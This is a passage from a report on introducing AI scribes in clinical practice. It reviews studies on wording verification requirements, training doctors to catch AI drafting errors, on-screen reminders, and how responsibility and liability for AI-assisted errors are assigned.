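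*Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in the United States that found no backlash. In the largest, 606 adults imagined that their employer either required a vaccination against a new disease or preferred it but left the decision to them. Their average intention to get vaccinated, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.59 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. The requirement had about the same effect on people who were prone to reactance as on everyone else.

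The two teams mostly measured different things, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sprengholz and colleagues measured resentment and its effect on other behaviour, while Albarracin and colleagues measured willingness to do what the employer required. A person can resent a rule, obey it and become less cooperative about something else. The teams still partly disagree, because Sprengholz and colleagues also found, in a second experiment with 579 Americans, that people with more reactance were more willing to look for ways to avoid the compulsory vaccine.

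Both teams asked members of the public what they intended to do in imagined situations. Neither studied clinicians choosing how to work, and Sprengholz and colleagues deliberately excluded 22 health professionals from their American sample.

Vaccination also differs from verification, which limits what hospitals can learn from either team. A vaccine protects a resentful person as well as a willing one, and a clinic can record that the person received it. A clinic has no such proof that a resentful doctor read a draft before signing it. Even if a requirement makes people more likely to perform a visible act, it may not make them more attentive. The experiments give hospitals reason to explain the rule and to expect that an explanation will soften strong opposition without removing it, but no reason to make checking optional.

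### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

Doctors may also care how the rule makes them look to their peers. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to judge a fictional physician who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions, in which the physician used no AI, used AI as the primary tool for making the decision, or used AI to verify the decision.

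| How the physician used AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the primary decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Presenting the AI as a verification tool reversed just over half of the drop in the physician's ratings. The clinicians marked the physician down even though they considered AI somewhat useful for ensuring accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7).

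The experiment used AI to check the physician's work, so it didn't test what a verification requirement asks for, which is a physician correcting a faulty AI draft. Colleagues might think well of a physician who did this, because a person still makes the final judgement. Or they might penalise any visible use of AI, in which case a label on the note would make them respect the physician somewhat less. Writing notes also probably matters less to a physician's reputation than choosing a treatment, so the penalty for using an AI scribe could be smaller.

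The sample also has weaknesses. The researchers advertised the survey on a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and another 123 people started it but didn't finish. The volunteers all came from one health system and judged a single kind of case.

Yang's results lend some support to appealing to doctors' professional skill. If doctors fear that using AI makes them look less able, a notice could present checking as work that requires their expertise, though no experiment has tested this. Whatever reason it gives for checking, the notice should state plainly that the doctor checks the draft, because a phrase such as "AI verification" could also mean that software checks the doctor.

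### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have given clinicians the same verification requirement in different words and measured how well they then checked AI output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier experiments on how people respond to faulty AI output, but these varied features of the output, such as expressions of uncertainty, explanations or highlighting. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and six written cases. This trial comes closer because its aim was to change how critically doctors treat AI advice, but it tested a behavioural nudge rather than the wording of a duty to check.

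A hospital that chooses a wording therefore has to extrapolate from soap dispensers, interviews and imagined vaccination policies.

### One rule in three wordings

Suppose a group of practices wants to announce its rule on changed doses. Every version of the notice contains the same instructions:

> Before you sign an AI-drafted note, read it through and compare every changed dose with the new prescription. You may do this after each patient or at the end of the session. We audit a sample of notes every month.

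The three versions of the notice differ only in their opening sentence. The same doctor, who took part in the pilot, signs all three. If the patient-focused notice came from a respected colleague and the monitoring notice from a manager, nobody could tell whether the purpose or the messenger had made the difference. Every version includes the line about audit because a practice shouldn't hide monitoring to make a rule more welcome.

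| Opening sentence | What the evidence predicts | Why the prediction could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Checking the draft protects your patient from a wrong dose." | More checking than with the other two at first, as Grant and Hofmann found with soap and gel; little lasting gain, as Vander Weg and colleagues found | Doctors may already know that a wrong dose is dangerous |
| "Checking the draft protects you if a patient complains." | Little effect, like the "you" sign | Doctors may fear a complaint more than an infection |
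| "Checking the draft shows us that you are following the rules." | The most reactance, judging by McDermott's interviews; more visible activity, but not necessarily more careful reading | Some doctors may work more carefully when they expect an audit |

The patient-focused version is the best default. It has the only experimental support, however modest, and it gives the real reason for the rule. Grant and Hofmann suggest that a sign might arouse more empathy if it mentioned "the patient in this room" instead of patients in general. The first version refers to "your patient" for this reason, although they didn't test the idea.

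To test the wordings, the group could randomly assign one to each practice, since doctors who share a coffee room would soon compare notices. If it has too few practices for that, it could randomise individual doctors and accept that some will see another version. It should then measure three things separately:

- Acceptance, with a short anonymous survey that includes the four questions on reactance.
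- Compliance, by recording how often doctors open the new prescription before they sign a draft with a changed dose.
- Detection, by counting how many seeded errors doctors find in test drafts, which should never enter a real patient's record.

The survey alone could mislead the group, because a trial of responsibility statements suggests that people can welcome a framing that worsens their judgement. The group should also measure twice, for example after two weeks and after six months, to see whether any benefit lasts once the notice is no longer new.

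The test needs more doctors than most organisations would guess. Suppose doctors find 33% of seeded errors with one wording and 43% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors that doctors must review under each wording is roughly:

7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ (0.43 − 0.33)² ≈ 366

The figure 7.84 reflects the chosen significance level and the chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that every result is independent, but one doctor's results tend to be related because careful doctors find more errors than hurried ones. If each doctor reviews ten errors and the correlation between one doctor's results is 0.1, the number of errors needed for each wording grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 695. That requires 70 doctors for each wording, or 210 for all three. Randomising whole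 practices would require still more, because doctors who work together tend to have similar habits. Biro's simulation, with 20 doctors, would have been far too small for this comparison.

A large health system could run such a test, but a single practice can't. It can instead use McDermott's method and ask a few doctors, including at least one who dislikes the scribe, to read a draft of the notice and say aloud what they think of each sentence. Their comments will show whether they understand what they have to compare with what, and which phrases sound like an accusation, but not which wording leads to better checking.

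## Teaching clinicians where the tool goes wrong

Doctors may see a notice telling them to read a draft before signing it, but if they have never seen their AI scribe record a physical examination that didn't happen, they may not think to check for one. Training can teach them how the tool fails and let them practise finding its errors. Some employers are also legally required to train staff who use AI. But doctors who have taken a general course on AI still accept serious errors in its output.

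### Physicians who had already taken a course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a trial, run from June to August 2025, of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

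Physicians who received only sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with some flawed advice.

Each piece of wrong advice probably lowered scores by more than the 14-point average loss across the six cases. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so if the groups scored the same on those cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss on the flawed cases was about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.70).

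The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. The group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't show this either, because all 60 of its physicians had also trained in AI. A manager can conclude only that 20 hours of general training is not enough by itself.

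### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result reflects the effect of wrong information in general, not automation bias. If so, the same errors from a colleague would have had a similar effect. Qazi's trial can't rule this out because all the advice came from ChatGPT, with no comparison group reading the same flawed text under a colleague's name.

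*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a very similar experiment. Physicians evaluated X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. Inaccurate advice misled physicians regardless of its supposed source, which supports the reply.

Outside the laboratory, however, doctors receive advice from software and from colleagues in different ways. According to the same account, doctors often ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, and then discuss it together. An AI scribe produces a finished note for every consultation, so doctors may sign more of its errors even if they are no more gullible towards software than towards people.

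The reply affects what a course should teach more than whether a hospital should require checking. If doctors placed special trust in machines, a course could concentrate on making them more sceptical of AI. If wrong information misleads them whoever supplies it, they need practice in testing statements against evidence, which a verification requirement also involves.

### Medical knowledge and knowledge about AI

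Medical experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

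Other physicians have done better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. A persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis misled laypeople, but the physicians' accuracy held steady. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians weren't significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, but their confidence better matched whether they were right.

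These results suggest that a course should make doctors use their medical knowledge. A lecture on how language models predict words won't help a doctor notice an implausible dose. The results also suggest that trainees need more practice than their seniors, although hospitals may assume that younger doctors need less help with software.

To find out whether training helps doctors detect errors, researchers would have to test doctors on drafts with deliberately inserted errors, train half of them and test everyone again. But training on AI scribes itself seems to be lacking. *From authoring to editing* reviewed 25 leading American medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered scribes.

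In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnostic case. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Because all the students heard the lecture, the study measured the effect of the chatbot, not the teaching.

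### Reminders at the point of use

Qazi's group tried a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to receive advice from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with two reminders. As before, each physician assessed six written cases and could choose whether to consult the advice, which contained deliberate errors for three of the cases.

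The first reminder, at the top of the advice panel, showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light for the particular case. According to the trial's registry record, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

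Physicians who saw the reminders scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small. Because the physicians saw both reminders together, the trial can't show which of them worked. The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and flawed advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from resisting errors.

The traffic light may do worse in a hospital. One of the three models that rated the advice had written it. The researchers had also planted the errors, and software may recognise an altered recommendation more easily than a mistake that several models would make themselves. The programs that Fox and colleagues tested missed most omissions in scribe notes, so a green light could reassure a doctor about a note that leaves out the patient's fall.

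Even a tool's accuracy rate needs careful wording. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 people classify tissue samples from fictitious patients with the help of a fictitious AI. Some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was correct 80% of the time, and others nothing about its accuracy. Those who read "20% wrong" followed fewer incorrect suggestions, although the two figures are equivalent. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors gave some protection, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI. Doctors who know the medicine may respond differently, because the researchers invented the diseases to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results.

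The reminder in Qazi's trial gave ChatGPT's accuracy, but an error rate might have worked better. Hospitals can easily test this. A practice could state the figure from its own pilot as "about one draft in 19 contains a serious error".

### A course, a reminder or both

Physicians in both groups of the 2026 trial had completed at least ten hours of training with language models. The trial therefore compared a course plus reminders with a course alone, and it found some added benefit from the reminders. No one appears to have compared untrained doctors who get reminders with trained doctors who don't, so it is unclear whether a hospital could use reminders and drop the course.

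A course can teach clinicians about weaknesses that are too complicated to explain in a line on the screen. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes in simulated consultations where the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe copied 11 of them into the note and the other copied 12. They did worst when the interpreter misreported the patient's words, with one scribe copying eight of those ten mistakes and the other copying all ten. A doctor who speaks only English cannot spot such an error in the note, because the note matches what the interpreter said. The doctor has to prevent it by confirming the main points with the patient through the interpreter.

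A reminder has the advantage of appearing when the doctor is about to sign. But Qazi's physicians used theirs in one supervised session of about 75 minutes, and the hand-hygiene trials suggest that people soon stop noticing a fixed message. The practice should therefore teach skills in the course and use on-screen reminders for facts about the particular note. Some useful reminders don't need a language model. The software may already have a record that the consultation took place by telephone, so it can highlight any examination findings. It can also highlight symptoms when an interpreter was present.

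### When doctors reject sound output

A course that shows doctors one error after another could teach them to distrust all of the tool's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a tool after seeing it fail, even when it was performing as well as expected. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies by Cabitza and colleagues in which ignoring an AI system's second opinion was a more common and more consequential failure than relying on it too much.

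In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The researchers then counted only the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and physicians who were right at first resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Because the AI was usually right, physicians had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They rejected good advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 17 times.

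The citations affected both kinds of decision:

| | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

These physicians had looked at the sources, so telling them to check the citations wouldn't have solved the problem. A course should teach doctors to look for evidence that the tool didn't select, such as the original note or the current guideline. But the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged for themselves which sources seemed supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

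To test for both failures, a practice has to mix sound drafts with faulty ones. Suppose doctors dispute 50% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones before a course, and 80% and 40% afterwards. If the practice counted only the errors found, the course would look like a success. Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime) to separate the ability to tell good from bad from a general readiness to object:

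d′ = z(share of faulty drafts disputed) − z(share of sound drafts disputed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Before the course, d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28, and afterwards it is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. The doctors have become more suspicious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling the drafts apart.

At UC Davis's rate of serious errors, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day sees about one faulty draft and 19 sound ones. With the extra suspicion, the doctor would catch 0.32 more errors a day and dispute 5.7 more sound drafts, or about 18 for each extra error caught. This may be worthwhile if the doctor only opens the transcript for half a minute and leaves the text alone, but not if the doctor deletes true statements, because each deletion creates an omission. The test should therefore count changes to correct statements and ignore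 doubts that the doctor resolved by checking.

### A course for one practice

The course should start with errors from the practice's own pilot, because different scribes make different errors. These should be sorted by type, as UC Davis did. The introduction can be short. *Chart smarter not harder* describes a course for first-year physician assistant students that opened with a ten-minute online module. The students then acted out a consultation, edited the scribe's note with feedback from teachers, and used the scribe with a simulated patient. That course needed no new staff or funding.

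Learners should spend most of the training time checking drafts with seeded errors. They can't find an omission unless they know what happened in the consultation, so they should watch a short film of it or act it out first. They should see several consultations before checking any of the drafts, as often happens in a real clinic.

The practice can use realistic errors from published tests. The first three examples below come from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which tested a scribe that could see medicine packets as well as hear the conversation. The fourth adapts an interpreter's mistake from the study of interpreted consultations.

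| In the consultation | In the practice draft | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes dutasteride with tamsulosin. | Solifenacin with tamsulosin | The packet or the medication list |
| The packet says 145 mg. | 160 mg | The packet or the prescription |
| The patient is allergic to prawns. | "Allergies: nil known." | The record, memory or the transcript |
| The patient says "I do not hear that well", and the interpreter leaves it out. | Nothing about hearing | Asking the patient again through the interpreter |
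| The patient mentions a fall halfway through. | The fall appears last, after a long paragraph about sleep. | Judging what mattered most |

*From authoring to editing* recommends starting with one obvious type of error and moving on to subtler ones. The error in the last row is the hardest to spot because every statement in the draft is true, so a trainee needs clinical judgement to see what is wrong.

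Learners should get feedback immediately after each draft, including which source would have exposed any error they missed. Before seeing the feedback, they should estimate how many errors they caught. Hayden's students couldn't tell good influence from bad, and most of Biro's doctors trusted the drafts after missing errors in them, so doctors who rely on their own impression may never learn that they need to read more carefully. The feedback should also point out any correct statement the learner changed.

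A final test could use eight filmed consultations of three minutes, each with a draft to check. Five drafts would contain ten errors between them, and the other three would contain none. Doctors would need 24 minutes to watch the films and 16 to check the drafts, at two minutes each. No study establishes the right pass mark. If it is at least eight of the ten errors, a doctor who catches 80% of errors on average has a 68% chance of reaching it, and one who catches 60% has a 17% chance. A second attempt with new drafts raises those chances to 90% and 31%, so the practice should offer one before judging anyone. To pass, doctors should also have to leave nearly all the correct statements unchanged.

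Doctors will probably do better in the test than at work, because they know that the drafts contain errors and they have time to look for them. The practice can reuse the method in an audit, but passing the test doesn't prove that a doctor checks carefully on a busy evening.

Doctors also need retraining when the software changes, and the practice can't expect them to notice the change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, then reduced its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only six of the 48 reported the decline unprompted, and 18 did so when asked about changes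 in the system.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, which many researchers recommend as a way to keep people thinking. In the final block, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The evidence for requiring doctors to write down their own diagnosis first is therefore weaker than the rule's popularity suggests, although Schlicker and colleagues think it may help preserve diagnostic skill. The experiment used a sudden and extreme failure. A scribe update is likely to change less, but smaller changes should be even harder to notice.

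When the supplier announces a major update, the practice should run its filmed consultations through the new version and compare the drafts with the old ones. If the errors have changed, doctors should check a few of the new drafts and get feedback before they use the update with patients. The practice should also tell them which old errors have disappeared, so that they don't spend their limited time looking for them.

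## Assigning accountability for checking and for errors

A doctor who has passed the practice's test will still eventually sign off on a wrong dose. The patient, the employer and perhaps a court will then want to know who is responsible, and each may mean something different by "responsible".

### What "responsible" can mean

When an organisation tells staff that "the clinician remains responsible", it may mean that the clinician must check the draft, which the organisation can settle in its own rules. It may also mean that the clinician will answer to the employer if the check fails. Managers decide that, and they can also hold others accountable, such as whoever booked the clinic too full to leave time for checking. Or it may mean that the clinician is legally liable to the patient, which courts decide under national law, regardless of the organisation's policy.

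*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, finds that people often confuse clinical responsibility, legal liability, the hospital's duties and the vendor's duties. In one case it cites, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 clots that went undiagnosed.

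A doctor who hears the phrase is likely to assume that it means doing the check and also facing any disciplinary hearing or lawsuit. A manager may conclude that nobody else needs to do anything.

### Should clinicians carry the duty alone?

Professional regulators hold that clinicians can't transfer their duty to a machine, and most official guidance on AI scribes agrees. This makes sense because nobody can discipline a scribe or ask it to explain itself, and the doctor is usually the only person who both heard the patient and sees the draft before it enters the record. If the duty could pass to the software, doctors would have less reason to open the transcript. Patients also want a person to answer for their care. "There has to be a physician behind it," one patient said in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians in that study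 accepted the responsibility but objected that they have no control over how the systems work.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) take this objection further in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*. They warn that companies which simply add a clinician as the final checkpoint may turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who take the blame for harm that developers' and managers' earlier decisions helped cause. Clinicians who expect this may refuse to use the tool at all, which is the "off-switch" of the title.

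The white paper draws on simulated consultations about diabetes and obstetrics, in which clinicians saw actors playing patients and used six versions of a decision-support tool. The tool gave advice on treatment and did not write notes. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is good evidence that clinicians fear being held liable, but weak evidence of how courts rule. The MPS Foundation, which funded the work, belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in limiting their liability.

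Opinion among clinicians is less uniform than the white paper suggests. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked junior doctors who is responsible when a patient is harmed and AI was involved. Of those who answered, 38% held the clinician solely responsible, 24% the clinician and the hospital, 21% the clinician and the developer, and 14% the hospital and the developer. None held the developer solely responsible. In a survey of more than 1,000 endoscopy patients, reported in Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?*, most held both the endoscopist and the hospital responsible for a device's mistakes.

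The regulators and their critics mostly address different questions. A doctor can have a duty to check every dose while the vendor is responsible for a software update that garbled doses, and the employer for a schedule that left no time to check. The two positions conflict only if an employer or vendor treats the doctor's duty as a reason to neglect its own. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) make the related point that oversight requires competence and independent judgement, and that a human's formal presence doesn't guarantee either.

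### An experiment with responsibility statements

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether the way an organisation divides responsibility changes how well doctors diagnose. They enrolled 105 licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese survey platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96.

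Each physician worked through ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the software gave the physician the option to revise.

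Before starting, physicians in three of the four groups read a statement that divided accountability between clinicians and the AI's developers. The first group's statement gave clinicians full responsibility, and the second's divided it equally. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", physicians also saw reminders of accountability when they and the AI disagreed. The control group was given no division of accountability.

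| Group (24 physicians each) | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | | 0.150 |
| Full clinician responsibility | 0.596 | +0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 |
| Cues at the moment of disagreement | 0.717 | +0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 |

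Physicians in the control group diagnosed about six of the ten cases correctly, and those who saw the cues diagnosed about seven. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no measurable difference. Those who shared equal responsibility got about five right. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their results much less closely.

Physicians with equal responsibility and those who saw the cues also found the work less demanding and the collaboration more effective than the control group did. A hospital that chose between these two arrangements based on physicians' preferences might well have picked the one with the worst diagnoses.

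The results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. With 24 physicians in each group, the benefit of the cues could be anywhere from half a case to two cases in ten. The physicians knew which statement they had read, which may have affected how readily they revised. Liu and Wu recorded their plans on a public website before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but published a notice advising readers to assess the claims carefully.

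The equal group sizes are also odd. Simple randomisation followed by nine exclusions would leave exactly 24 physicians in every group about once in a thousand attempts. The platform may have filled each group to a quota, but the paper doesn't describe one.

The confidence measure is less informative than it looks. Liu and Wu define it as the difference between confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1, and correctness, which is 0 or 1. If they had calculated it case by case, a gap of 0.040 would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in any of their wrong answers. They more likely compared average confidence with average accuracy, which would let a physician who is equally sure of right and wrong answers still score well.

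### Better checking or more agreement?

Physicians could revise only when they disagreed with ChatGPT, so the whole gain had to come from those cases. If ChatGPT was usually right, physicians could have improved just by deferring to it more often. Physicians who saw the cues did agree with ChatGPT and change their diagnoses more often than the control group.

The physicians with equal responsibility also changed their answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so. The groups started with similar accuracy, but the physicians with equal responsibility finished with 2.2 fewer correct diagnoses out of ten than those who saw the cues. If both groups really changed their answers about equally often, the physicians who saw the cues must have been better at choosing which advice to accept. This is the best evidence in the trial that the cues improved judgement.

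The evidence isn't conclusive, because a trial this small could easily miss a real difference in starting accuracy or in how often physicians revised their answers. Liu and Wu don't report how often ChatGPT was right, or how many physicians changed from a wrong answer to a right one or from right to wrong. Chanda and colleagues used those last two counts to separate useful from harmful reliance. The trial also can't show whether the mention of responsibility mattered or whether any prompt to look again at that moment would have worked as well.

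The design also let the software proceed when the physician and ChatGPT made the same wrong diagnosis. A hospital that copied the design would leave those errors uncorrected, and doctors might learn to treat agreement with the AI as proof that a diagnosis is right.

With an AI scribe, the doctor has usually written nothing that the software could compare the draft with, so it would need another source. For the dizzy patient, it could point out that the draft and the new prescription don't match, and remind the doctor that they are responsible for the dose. It couldn't do the same for the fall in the bathroom, because nothing else in the record mentions it.

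### Older experiments on accountability

In the 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulations to study whether accountability reduces automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who published a paper on the subject in 2000, were among the first. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students tracked a moving target, watched gauges and marked their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

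The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation conflicted with the instrument readings, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

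*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

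These findings seem to contradict Liu and Wu, who found no benefit from full responsibility. The most likely explanation is that physicians already consider themselves responsible for their diagnoses, so they learned nothing new from the statement. Students in a laboratory don't already feel this responsibility, so accountability can make a difference for them. If so, a hospital gains little by reminding doctors in a policy that they are responsible. It may gain more by making them expect someone to look at their results, for example through audits.

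### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The participants decided whether the radiologist was liable.

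In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed. Just over 56% of people sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

Information about the AI's reliability made jurors more lenient. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

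The same group then varied how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants acting as jurors read about the same brain scan, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

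The second reading helped the radiologist's defence, but the patient suffered the same brain damage. A hospital shouldn't assume that a procedure that impresses jurors also catches more errors. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't protect participants when the AI failed.

Jurors also consider whether the AI's advice matched normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about an AI's treatment recommendation (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint, so the researchers asked German physicians as well as laypeople.

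In every version, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the physician had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated following the advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, while German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings for following and rejecting the advice differed little.

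These results challenge the worry that the law punishes doctors for listening to AI, but they have limits. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the American participants, mostly under rules they had fixed in advance, and recruited the German physicians from only four academic hospitals. No participants in these studies heard a cross-examination or discussed the case with other jurors.

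None of the studies covers the usual problem with an AI scribe, in which the doctor signs a draft that contains the AI's mistake. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helps a radiologist who contradicted the AI, because it gives them a reason to think that the AI could have been wrong. With a scribe, the same information might hurt the doctor, who may look careless for signing a faulty draft after a warning that one in 19 contains a serious error.

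Cambridge Judge Business School describes two studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues in which people held hospitals more responsible for harm, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They reacted less strongly when doctors combined the AI's output with their own independent assessment. Choi and colleagues distinguish this from "sequential" work, in which the AI produces something and the doctor then reviews it. AI scribes are sequential by design, so a hospital can't count on the milder reaction just because a doctor signed the note.

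### Careful checking or defensive deference

Fear of liability can make doctors check the AI more carefully, but it can also make them follow it to protect themselves, which is called defensive deference. Which response is more likely depends largely on whether wrongly following the AI or wrongly overriding it leaves evidence.

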